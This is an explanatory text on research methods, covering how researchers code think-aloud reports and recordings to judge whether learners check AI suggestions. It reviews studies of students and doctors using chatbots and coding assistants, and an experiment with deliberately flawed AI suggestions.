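The scheme has no code for a right decision made for a wrong reason, because coders can't identify one from the learner's words alone. They record the criterion the learner states, then judge whether it bears on what makes the suggestion sound or flawed. Ines left out the invented theory because it went against her argument, but that criterion has nothing to do with whether the theory exists. Lena would have done something similar if she had accepted a mean of eight because eight is one of the measurements.

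At least two people normally code part of the material separately, so that the researchers can measure how well they agree. The usual statistic, *kappa*, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 segments as checks. By chance they would agree on about 68 segments, with four marked by both and 64 by neither. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Despite the 84 per cent agreement, the second coder marked only 12 of the first coder's 20 checks. Correcting for chance matters most when a code is uncommon, as checks will be in some studies. Kolomitro and colleagues set a minimum kappa of 0.60 and repeated the discussion and coding whenever they fell below it.

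Two coders can reach a high kappa and still be wrong. If both have learned to treat "it looks right" as a guess, they will agree every time, even though that code may be wrong. The same goes for a person and a language model that code by the same instructions. It helps if coders don't know whether the learner decided correctly. A coder who knows that Lena was right about the median may be tempted to credit her with a check.

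### Doctors who described their answers afterwards

Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, coded retrospective reports to find out how experts had reached each answer. Twenty-two specialists in internal medicine answered 32 multiple-choice questions from American medical examinations. Each question described a patient and asked for the most likely diagnosis. The doctors had up to 60 seconds to read it and then seven seconds to choose among five options. Durning and colleagues picked 14 questions that most examinees got right and 18 that fewer than a fifth had answered correctly.

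The researchers wanted to distinguish *non-analytic* reasoning, in which a doctor recognises a familiar pattern, from *analytic* reasoning, in which she compares possible diagnoses step by step. They had the doctors think aloud after the test because they feared that talking during it would interfere with the answers, and with pattern recognition in particular. The drawback was that the earliest questions were about a quarter of an hour old by the end of the test, as the doctors spent an average of about 33 seconds on each question.

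Two coders settled the definitions on about 15 per cent of the data, then gave each answer a single code without using information on question difficulty. They coded an answer as analytic if the doctor explicitly compared diagnoses or other key data, as non-analytic if she put the patient's features together into a pattern and named the disease, and as combined if she did both. They coded it as a guess if she said she was unsure of the correct answer. Durning and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed.

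| Code | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Estimated chance that an answer with this code was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-analytic | 56% | 33% | 55% |
| Combined | 30% | 29% | 43% |
| Analytic | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| Guess | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| Could not be coded | 3% | 5% | 31% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it and the doctors' average score of 13.55 out of 32. Durning and colleagues give higher chances of a correct answer: about 60 per cent for non-analytic answers, 50 per cent for combined ones and 30 to 35 per cent for analytic ones. Their figures are too high because the doctors got more than half of the questions wrong; they would be right if correct and wrong answers had been equally common. The codes are in the same order in both sets of estimates.

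These results do not mean that analysis leads to mistakes. A doctor who recognises a disease has no need to compare alternatives, so the analytic answers probably include many cases in which nothing familiar came to mind. Durning and colleagues likewise suggest that a question's difficulty depends on whether the doctor has seen similar cases before.

For research on AI suggestions, the most useful result may be that more than half of the correct answers came from recognition. If learners who know their subject behave in the same way, researchers who count only the checks that learners spell out will miss much of the knowledge behind their correct decisions. Counting every recognition as a check would be just as wrong, because a learner who recognises the chatbot's answer may be comparing it with what she knows, or she may already have had the answer, in which case it is independent agreement.

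The code for guesses did fairly well, since the answers that doctors said were guesses were right about 15 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from picking at random among five options. Guesses made up only 4 per cent of the correct answers, but that share would be higher for learners who accept or reject suggestions, because a guess between two options is right far more often. The definition is also loose, because a doctor who says she is unsure may still have good grounds for her choice, and one who guessed may not admit it.

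Doctors who used more words did not score significantly higher. Those who had worked more hours in the previous two days used more words (a correlation of 0.57). Durning and colleagues suspect that tiredness weakens pattern recognition and forces doctors to reason more explicitly. Whatever the cause, a coder should not take a long explanation as a sign of a more thorough check.

### Anatomy students who spoke or wrote

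Kolomitro and colleagues studied 92 anatomy undergraduates. Ten thought aloud in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, and 82 answered a written questionnaire. All worked on a set of six multiple-choice questions, which ranged from recalling facts to applying knowledge in new situations. The researchers identified 16 strategies. Eleven were known from earlier research, and the anatomy students added five, such as picturing a structure or using a mnemonic.

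Two of the 16 codes matter most here, *checking* and *recognizing/familiarity*. *Checking* meant explaining why an option was right or wrong by comparing it with one's knowledge or with the data in the question. Retrieving facts from class, notes or the textbook was coded separately as *recalling*. *Recognizing/familiarity* meant judging an option without a rationale or because it was familiar. The scheme used for Lena instead codes these two kinds of judgment separately, because a student who has met the point before may have something to test the suggestion against.

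The strategies did not lead to consistent results. Students who related a question to their own lives, for example by remembering how their knees moved in sport, were right every time in the interviews, but in the questionnaires, students who did this on the middle level of question were wrong 81 per cent of the time. With ten people in the interviews and six questions in all, chance may explain much of the difference. The two formats also produced different kinds of data. The questionnaire asked students about their use of strategies, and by Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, answers to such questions are weaker evidence than unprompted talk. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote down their ideas evaluated and censored them more than people who spoke.

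### Whether people know why they decided

All of these codes assume that people's words bear some relation to their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report what caused their choices and judgements. One of their examples is a puzzle Norman Maier used in 1931, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

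Nisbett and Wilson also asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by looking back at their thinking, so their explanations are right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one.

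To test this idea, Nisbett and a colleague asked women to read a job applicant's file and judge how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about how the facts affected judgements of intelligence. For the other three qualities, the women's reports were almost unrelated to the facts' actual effects. Each of these correlations rests on only five pairs of averages, so the exact values are unreliable, and the averages can't show whether some of the women knew what had influenced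 them.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude from this experiment that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the situation in general terms. Researchers could apply the same standard to learners who explain their decisions about AI suggestions. They could show other students the suggestion and the decision, and ask why someone might have decided that way. If those students give the same reasons as the learners, the learners' accounts may be no more than plausible stories.

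Ericsson and Simon reply that people give inaccurate reports when researchers ask about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer the answer. The stocking buyers could presumably have said what they looked at and what they thought about each pair, but they had no memory of what caused their preference. Ericsson and Simon also point out that the people in Maier's study who left out the hint were those who described the solution as coming to them in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned it. This fits their theory, because a thought that leads straight to the solution may be gone from short-term memory before anyone can report it. But forgetting the real hint doesn't explain why other people credited a useless one.

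The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and can describe intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a professor of psychology, reported that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image but doubt that it explains how he solved the puzzle. Ericsson and Simon want participants to report their thoughts and leave theories about those thoughts to the researcher.

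The dispute therefore casts most doubt on answers to "why?" questions. Asking sooner doesn't solve the problem, since Nisbett and Wilson usually asked within moments of the choice. Lena's sum is much safer evidence, because she voiced it as she worked it out and could hardly have reached forty without adding up the numbers. The researcher still has to infer that the sum led her to accept the mean, but this is reasonable, since she said yes only after finishing it.

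### What to do with "it looked right"

Lena said "it looks right" about the median while she was deciding. This is good evidence that she had a favourable impression, but it doesn't show where the impression came from. She may have spotted the middle number at once, liked the confident wording, or said it out of habit. If she had instead said "it looked right" afterwards, when a researcher asked why she accepted the median, it would be even weaker evidence, because almost anyone would say that about an answer they had accepted.

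A coder should therefore record an endorsement without a reason as just that, rather than as a guess or a check. Nobody had asked Lena for reasons, so the lack of one does not show that she failed to check the answer. She may have recognised it, or she may have accepted it without comparing it with anything.

When researchers add up the codes, they can report a range. Lena certainly checked one of her five decisions and said she guessed on another. The other three are unclear, so she checked between one and four of the five. To report a single figure, researchers would have to make an unstated assumption about what she meant.

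Planting errors in the AI's suggestions could help show whether Lena is checking them when she says "it looks right." If she says this about correct medians but objects to wrong ones, she must be comparing them with something, even if she never says what. If she says it about both, her approval has little to do with whether the median is correct.

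## What recordings of learners working with AI have found

Researchers have recorded people using AI tools on real tasks, mostly beginners writing short programs. Some recordings clearly show a student checking a suggestion or ignoring it without reading it. Many other decisions remain unclear, even when researchers recorded the screen, speech and eye movements. In the programming studies, researchers did not plant errors, so participants dealt with whatever the tool produced.

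### Twenty-one beginners and one short program

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, recorded 21 of the 27 students in an introductory programming course at a small American university. Each student had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor as the user types. An automatic grader ran each submission against test cases.

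The students first practised thinking aloud on a trivial program. During the task, a researcher noted what they said and did while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The students were interviewed afterwards. Two researchers then coded the notes line by line while watching a screen recording that showed where the student was looking. They coded four sessions separately, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.74, and divided the rest between them. Their codes covered stages of problem solving and *metacognitive difficulties*, which are failures to keep track of one's own understanding and progress. No code distinguished checking an AI suggestion from checking one's own program, so the evidence on checking comes from the descriptions of individual students.

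All but one of the students produced a working program. Prather and colleagues found metacognitive difficulties in ten students, who accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions on average. The other 11 accepted about a quarter. This is weak evidence that the struggling students checked less, because the two groups overlap a good deal and chance could easily produce the difference between the averages with so few students. Four of the ten accepted 22 per cent or less, while the fastest student in the study, who finished in five minutes, accepted 33 per cent. The researchers advise against using acceptance rates to judge how beginners work with these tools, because students may accept code that is wrong or that they don't understand.

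In one study of students programming with AI, the researchers concluded that struggling students finished with an "illusion of competence", meaning that they thought they understood more than they did. The evidence is that what students said didn't match the recordings. One student claimed to use ChatGPT like a personal tutor, but copied its program and then had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time and knew that they had failed. With AI help, nine of the ten struggling students got to a solution, and had less reason to notice what they didn't know.

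The case for an illusion of competence is convincing for some of these students. It is weaker for the group, because nobody tested the students afterwards and some had few illusions about their ability. One told the interviewer, "I really don't understand code at all", and another said during the session, "I am a failure." The reporting is also inconsistent. The label closest to an illusion of competence is "Progression", which means being behind in the course without realising it. The case descriptions give this label to three students, but the summary table gives it to four different students, apparently because two labels were swapped.

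The recordings show that interviews are a poor guide to AI use. One student said they had not used Copilot, but the recording shows them typing out several of its suggestions character by character. Prather and colleagues think the student may have intended to write that code anyway. If so, the student and Copilot arrived at the same code independently, and the student's answer was more accurate than a count of accepted suggestions would be.

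### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records *fixations*, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and the jumps between them. In the replays that Prather and colleagues used, each fixation is a red circle that grows the longer the student looks. The gaze record can provide evidence for some of the moments when a student stops talking during a think-aloud.

The student who finished in five minutes had named three variables when Copilot proposed a complete loop. The student read it carefully, looked back at the problem description, and accepted it. Comparing the suggestion with the task before deciding whether to accept it is good evidence of active verification, although a transcript might contain nothing at this point.

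Eye tracking is most informative when it shows that a learner did not look at a suggestion. Copilot offered another student a long block of code that solved a different problem, and the student began typing without looking at it. Ignoring the block was correct, but the decision cannot have depended on its contents, so it counts as a lucky guess. The same student later pasted a faulty program into ChatGPT, skipped the explanation, and looked straight at the code in the reply. They remodelled their own program on that code and ran it, and it passed every test. Running the program was a check, but the student could do it without understanding why the new code worked.

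Gaze data can show that a learner looked at a suggestion, but not whether she understood it. A third student spent two minutes reading ChatGPT's program, then wondered aloud why it needed three variables. The student looked back and forth between that program and their own but put the borrowed pieces in the wrong places. Later they compared the two versions closely, found no difference, and could not see why theirs still failed. They had forgotten to recompile it. Judged by gaze alone, this student seems to have checked more thoroughly than the one who finished in five minutes. Only the student's remarks and misplaced code show otherwise. A long fixation can mean careful reading or confusion, and someone who knows the material may need only a glance.

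### Accepting code with no sign of evaluation

Without a think-aloud instruction, a recording has many more silences to interpret. In *Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 volunteers from an introductory course of 110 students. They do not report asking the students to think aloud. The students had an hour for three Python tasks. They could use ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5, through a panel in the editor, but could not search the web. The researchers recorded the screen and the students' faces and voices, and logged every prompt and edit. Two of them coded the videos independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they do not report how often they agreed.

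The students sent 60 prompts, and the researchers sorted them by what the student did with the response:

| What the student did | Prompts | What the recording supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response with no sign of evaluating it | 18 | Nobody saw a check; silent reading or recognition remains possible |
| Took ideas from it and wrote their own code | 23 | The student processed the content, but may not have tested it |
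| Read it for some time, used none of it and wrote another prompt | 19 | The student probably rejected it, for reasons that are often unclear |

Amoozadeh and colleagues write in their discussion that students used the AI's responses to learn concepts in the other 70 per cent of cases. Their coding does not fully support this claim, because the 70 per cent includes the 19 responses that students apparently rejected.

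A student's next prompt sometimes shows why they were dissatisfied with a response. One student asked for help turning a sequence of numbers into a list, read the response, and asked again with the added condition "Without using a built-in function". He had evidently compared the response with a requirement he had in mind. The order of events can also show that a student and the AI reached the same answer independently. Another student solved a task correctly and only then asked ChatGPT for a solution, apparently to compare the two.

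For every task, three other students pasted the full description into ChatGPT at the start, sent no further prompts, and went on to submit without repeating any step. Two of them got all three tasks right and the third got all three wrong. The recordings make luck a more likely explanation for the first two students' success than an excellent sense of when to accept AI code, which is what their results alone would suggest. However, the recordings can't rule out that those two read the code and understood it.

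One of the two successful students rated her confidence in her programming ability at 2.58 out of 5 before the session and 1.75 after it. She had pasted in ChatGPT's answers as her own, and may have concluded that her success did not reflect her ability. Hers is a single case, but it shows that unchecked success does not always leave a student overconfident.

Amoozadeh and colleagues also observed that most students seldom ran their programs while working on them. This is better evidence that students didn't check than a blank face is, because running a program leaves a visible trace and reading it may not, but it covers only one kind of check.

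### Patterns of use and later test results

Unlike these two studies, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what learners could do afterwards. Its participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know a library called Trio. All of them had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could supply the correct code on request. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

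To see where the difference came from, the researchers watched the screen recordings and noted how long people spent writing queries, what kinds of question they asked, what errors they ran into and how long they spent coding. They then sorted users of the assistant into six patterns. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, gives the size and average score of each group in its summary:

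| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
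| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Asked the AI to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The bottom row matters most for research on checking. These four people repeatedly had the assistant check their code, so an observer who counted checks would rate them as careful, but they learned least. Asking the AI whether code is right can count as active verification because it can change a decision, yet learners can do it without judging the code themselves.

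The pattern in the top row differs from delegation only in the follow-up questions. In both patterns people took code that the AI had written, so a record of accepted suggestions would not distinguish them. The screen recordings do, although the comparison is between two people in the top row and four who delegated. The two who asked follow-up questions were checking their own understanding more than the code. The assistant could always produce correct code, so they had little chance to catch an error.

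Anthropic states that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose how to use the assistant. The engineers who asked about concepts may have been better at learning new libraries anyway. The researchers also used the quiz results to sort the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, so the two groups were bound to differ in score.

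The overall harm from AI may not generalise either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. Within the AI group, people who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Two trials with opposite overall results therefore found a similar contrast between ways of using AI. That makes the contrast more credible, but participants in both trials chose for themselves how to use the AI.

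### From sixteen people thinking aloud to an experiment with 308

An experiment can get around this self-selection by varying what the AI shows people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a think-aloud study to decide what to vary. Sixteen people whose experience with chatbots varied each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could open sources ChatGPT supplied but could not search the web themselves. None of them knew the answers beforehand, so they were less likely than people in the programming studies to agree with the AI because they had reached the same answer on their own.

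From what people said and did, the researchers identified three important features of the AI's responses. People said that fuller explanations made them readier to rely on an answer. They treated contradictions as a warning, and they looked for sources to verify details. The researchers may have prompted some of this interest in sources, because they had people repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, and one of the examples they offered asked for "supporting sources".

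In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with access to prepared responses from a fictitious AI called Theta. Kim and colleagues varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Everyone saw all the combinations.

The results bore out what the 16 participants in the think-aloud study had said about explanations persuading them. But explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect answers as well as correct ones, so finding an explanation persuasive was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. A remark such as "it explained it well" therefore does not by itself show that someone checked the answer.

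Sources worked better than explanations. They raised reliance on correct answers by less, but they lowered it on incorrect ones. That drop suggests that some people used what the sources contained, which fits what the first 16 participants had said about verifying details. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rarely clicked links, and even an unopened link can make an answer look respectable. But that effect alone should have raised reliance on incorrect answers too.

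People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Noticing a contradiction requires no knowledge of the subject, so beginners can do it too. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers, rather than being added by the researchers, so something else about those three questions could have made people doubtful.

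### Comparing what students say with what they revise

Researchers who study writing can compare a student's remarks with the text before and after revision. Tian, Liu and Zhang (2022) did this before chatbots were in common use, in *Self-Regulated Writing Strategy Use When Revising Upon Automated, Peer, and Teacher Feedback*. They followed Chinese undergraduates who revised an English essay three times, after feedback from a computer program, a classmate and the teacher. Thirty-six students filled in questionnaires, and four of them also thought aloud during each revision.

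One of those students talked about replacing words with synonyms as the program had advised, but adopted only one of its synonyms. The researchers asked why in an interview. A recording of the talk alone would have suggested that the student mostly followed the program, while the drafts alone would have shown one accepted suggestion and no sign of the student's intention. However, the interviews came after all the revisions, which were spread over about a month, so the student may have had to reconstruct the reason.

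In questionnaires, students reported using more "cognitive strategies", which include checking for grammar mistakes, with the program's feedback than with feedback from people. This doesn't show that they verified automated feedback more, because a student might check her essay for mistakes after the program flags some without checking whether the program was right.

### Doctors judging predictions in their own field

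Beginners often have little knowledge to check a suggestion against. Anjara and colleagues, who recorded the ten oncologists, hypothesized that doctors would use their years of training to judge the system by whether it relied on the clinical features they considered important themselves. Few beginners could make that comparison. It is a real evaluation, but it tests whether the system's reasoning looks familiar, and a prediction can rest on all the usual features and still be wrong for the patient.

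In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), ten hospital doctors judged predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Each doctor saw ten real cases with the patient's data, the prediction and three kinds of explanation. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. On average they agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones, so their discrimination, the gap between those two rates, was at most 28 points.

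Medical knowledge evidently did not guarantee that the doctors caught the errors, but this was not necessarily blind trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and a competent doctor might disagree with the hospital. The doctors did not record their own judgement first, so some may have reached the same conclusion from the patient's data. The researchers also showed all the correct predictions before the wrong ones, to avoid putting the doctors off, and this may have led the doctors to trust the later predictions too much.

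A think-aloud protocol could help separate these possibilities, but only two of the ten doctors thought aloud. Their recordings may explain how those two decided, but they can't explain the average for all ten. Experts also tend to put less of their thinking into words, which makes their recordings harder to code.

### How common is guessing?

Small studies are well suited to discovering that a behaviour exists, but estimating how many learners do it is much harder. If one learner in ten accepts code without reading it, a random sample of 21 has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one such learner.

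In the study by Amoozadeh and colleagues, students accepted 18 of 60 responses (30 per cent) with no sign of evaluation. If the 60 decisions were independent, the margin of error would run from about 20 to 43 per cent. But they came from only 15 students, each with their own habits. At the extreme, if each student always made the same decision, there would in effect be only 15 observations, and the range would widen to 13 to 55 per cent. Both ranges assume a random sample, but these students volunteered in return for bonus points.

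The answer also depends on whether researchers count prompts or solutions. Two students wrote more than a third of all the prompts, while the three who pasted in every task wrote only three each. A rate per prompt therefore gives the most weight to students who went back and forth with the chatbot. Requests for an entire solution made up a third of the prompts, but students began more than half of their AI-assisted solutions by pasting in the whole task.

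The 30 per cent figure includes students who may have recognised good code in silence and leaves out any who guessed but changed a line or two before moving on, so it is not an estimate of guessing. Researchers would need to know how often each of these happens to calculate a rate of guessing, and the recordings do not make that clear.

Supervision makes it even harder to generalise to homework. Students may read more carefully with a researcher in the room than at home, so the recordings may understate how often they accept code unchecked. Amoozadeh and colleagues stress that many students handed whole tasks to ChatGPT even while someone was watching. But the researchers had told the students that the results would not affect their grades, and students may take more care over work that counts. Nobody can tell from these recordings which influence is stronger.

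## Whether asking for reasons changes the behaviour being measured

Students may read a chatbot's answers more carefully when a researcher is watching, and more carefully still when asked to explain their decisions. A count of how often they check suggestions would then include checks caused by the study itself. The size of this effect, known as reactivity, depends heavily on what researchers ask people to say. On average, people who simply think aloud do about as well as people who work in silence. People who have to explain themselves tend to do better, which makes it harder to tell what they would have done unasked.

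### Thinking aloud and explaining

The main evidence is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in total. The studies compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task without reporting them.

| What people had to do | Performance compared with silence | Time compared with silence |
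|---|---|---|
| Think aloud | No detectable difference (correlation of −0.03) | Longer |
| Describe or explain their thoughts and actions | Better | Longer |

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this, since explaining makes people look for information they would not otherwise have had in mind. Ericsson helped write both the theory and the review, so tests by other researchers are useful.

It is less clear how much explaining helps. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) reports that the review covers 47 studies of plain thinking aloud and 27 of explaining, and that asking for explanations accounts for 24 per cent of the variation in performance in the second group. That would be a very large effect. But the review gives its result for thinking aloud as a correlation, and if the 24 per cent was originally a correlation of 0.24,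 explaining would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

Later tests of plain thinking aloud mostly agree with the review. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They compared 96 of these people with a control group of 60 who had the same problems but were not asked to think aloud. Those who thought aloud found a solution 49 per cent of the time and the control group 53 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The first group also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. Each problem had a three-minute limit, so working more slowly could have led them to miss a few solutions even if they reasoned in the same way. Both groups found the same problems hard, which fits that explanation.

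*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but need no mathematics. It found no difference in scores between people who thought aloud and a control group, but with 99 participants it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. *I see an IC* (2024) studied people working out how computer chips function and found no significant difference in solution times between those who talked during the task and those who talked about it afterwards.

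Thinking aloud can improve performance in some cases and harm it in others, even if its average effect is close to zero. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud during a test of abstract reasoning scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher than those who didn't. Younger adults showed no such gain, and neither group gained on three other tasks. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues in which people solved fewer spatial problems when they talked, but just as many verbal ones.

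Hertzum and Holmegaard's experiment may be relevant to tools that offer suggestions while the learner is typing. They asked 32 people to break number codes while small tasks interrupted them. Thinking aloud made people slower to respond to the interruptions, and its effect on how many codes they broke depended on the type of interruption. An unrequested suggestion in a code editor is also an interruption, so a student who is thinking aloud might respond to it later or miss it.

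Even asking for a numerical rating can change how people perform. Double and Birney report that students did better on a reasoning test when they rated their confidence after each question. In a later experiment with older adults, the ratings helped people who were sure of their reasoning ability and harmed the performance of those who were not. The effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". Researchers who ask students how confident they are in each AI suggestion may therefore change the students' later decisions, in different directions for different students.

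### Why the reassuring results may not carry over to AI suggestions

These experiments did not involve AI suggestions, and they mostly measured how well and how fast people worked. Someone who has to make 24 out of four numbers will think about the numbers whether or not she is talking, but a student who already has a chatbot's answer can accept it without thinking. Talking could therefore change the student's behaviour more, because she may find it awkward to accept an answer while being recorded if she has nothing to say about it.

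*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, lists several ways thinking aloud might change a doctor's reasoning. Talking may compete with the diagnosis for attention. Hearing herself may help the doctor remember, and closer reflection may lead her to new inferences. She may also want to impress the researcher. Closer reflection and the desire to impress seem especially likely to increase checking, because most students know they are supposed to check what a chatbot tells them.

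Asking for reasons could change students' behaviour without changing their performance scores. Students might check more suggestions but not know enough to find the errors, so their decisions would be no better. Every student thought aloud in the programming sessions that Prather and colleagues recorded, so we can't tell how often they would have read Copilot's suggestions if they had worked silently.

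### An experiment with required reasons

Researchers who want to know why a student accepted a suggestion often ask for a written reason. Unlike ordinary thinking aloud, this requires the student to produce a justification whether or not she had one, and she can revise it before anyone reads it. Byrd and colleagues warn that a request to explain can sound like a request to justify an answer, when the researcher wanted to know how the person reached it.

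Asking for explanations is also an established teaching technique. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves while they studied or solved problems. The prompts improved learning by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55). A researcher who asks for reasons is therefore measuring learners' behaviour with a technique known to help people learn.

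Tao and colleagues tested how much a request for reasons changes decisions about AI suggestions. Their experiment, on which the example of Ruth, Ines, Karl and Omar is based, took place during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. The language model GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four of them sound and four with a planted flaw:

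- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that did not suit a proposal, with the hypothesis placed after a long background section.

The first author read 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. The other five were meant to be sound but had faults, such as an overstated theoretical claim.

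Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions, and 64 to do the same and write a short reason for each decision. The suggestions appeared all at once, above a note that AI can make mistakes.

| | Decided alone | Decided with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 20 of 65 (31%) | 10 of 64 (16%) |
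| Median decision time if they accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time if they did not | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and at least as many sound ones. In the statistical model, the request for reasons multiplied the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by 0.27 and the odds of accepting a sound one by 1.49, though the second change could be due to chance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *interaction effect*, which measures how differently the request affected flawed and sound suggestions. It is 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.36. An interaction of 1 would mean that the request had changed both odds by the same factor. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Acceptance fell for each of the four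 flaws.

The change in the number of students who accepted everything is less certain (p = 0.068), and even if it is real, it can't be the whole explanation. If we leave those students out, the rates above imply that the rest accepted about 49 per cent of the flawed suggestions when they decided without giving reasons and 30 per cent when they gave reasons. Their discrimination was about 23 points without reasons and 53 points with them. The remaining groups are no longer random samples, but the request for reasons seems to have affected more than the students who would have accepted everything.

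Requiring students to decide about each suggestion separately made little difference to how many accepted them all. In a third group of 62, students could accept all the suggestions with a single choice, and 32 per cent did, compared with 31 per cent of students who had to make eight separate decisions without giving reasons.

Asking for reasons disturbs other measures, such as decision time. Students who accepted every suggestion and wrote a reason each time took about as long as more selective students who wrote no reasons. A researcher who treated two minutes as a sign of careful reading would misjudge many of the students who accepted everything, because they spent part of that time typing.

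### What the guessing model makes of the results

In the guessing model described earlier, discrimination equals the share of suggestions that students check. Deciding alone, students checked 81 − 65 = 16 per cent of the suggestions. With written reasons they checked 86 − 41 = 45 per cent. The other estimates follow from these:

| Estimate from the guessing model | Decided alone | Decided with a written reason |
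|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions checked | 16% | 45% |
| Share accepted when guessing | 77% | 75% |
| Share of correct acceptances that were lucky | 80% | 48% |
| Share of correct rejections that were lucky | 54% | 24% |

Of every 100 flawed suggestions, students who gave only a decision rejected 35 (16 by checking and 19 by lucky guesses). Students who also gave reasons rejected 59 (45 by checking and 14 by lucky guesses). In the model, students who guessed were about equally inclined to accept suggestions in both groups, so more checking accounts for almost all of the improvement and a more suspicious attitude for almost none.

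If the model is right, the request for reasons nearly tripled the behaviour it was supposed to reveal, so these estimates are not evidence that written reasons measure that behaviour well. Only students who were asked gave reasons, so their reasons cannot be compared with those of students who were not asked. If the request never led a student to accept a flawed suggestion she would otherwise have rejected, then 35 of the 59 explained rejections in every 100 would have happened anyway, and the other 24 happened only because of the request. About two in five of the explanations for rejecting a flaw would then describe decisions that students would not have made without the request.

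### The reasons behind the correct rejections

The written reasons suggest that the model makes the students look more careful than they were. The clearest evidence is in their responses to the made-up theory, which 24 students rejected because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Eighteen of them gave no other reason. One student asked why she should "propose evidence that goes against that". Only 14 responses mentioned a factual problem with the theory or its references.

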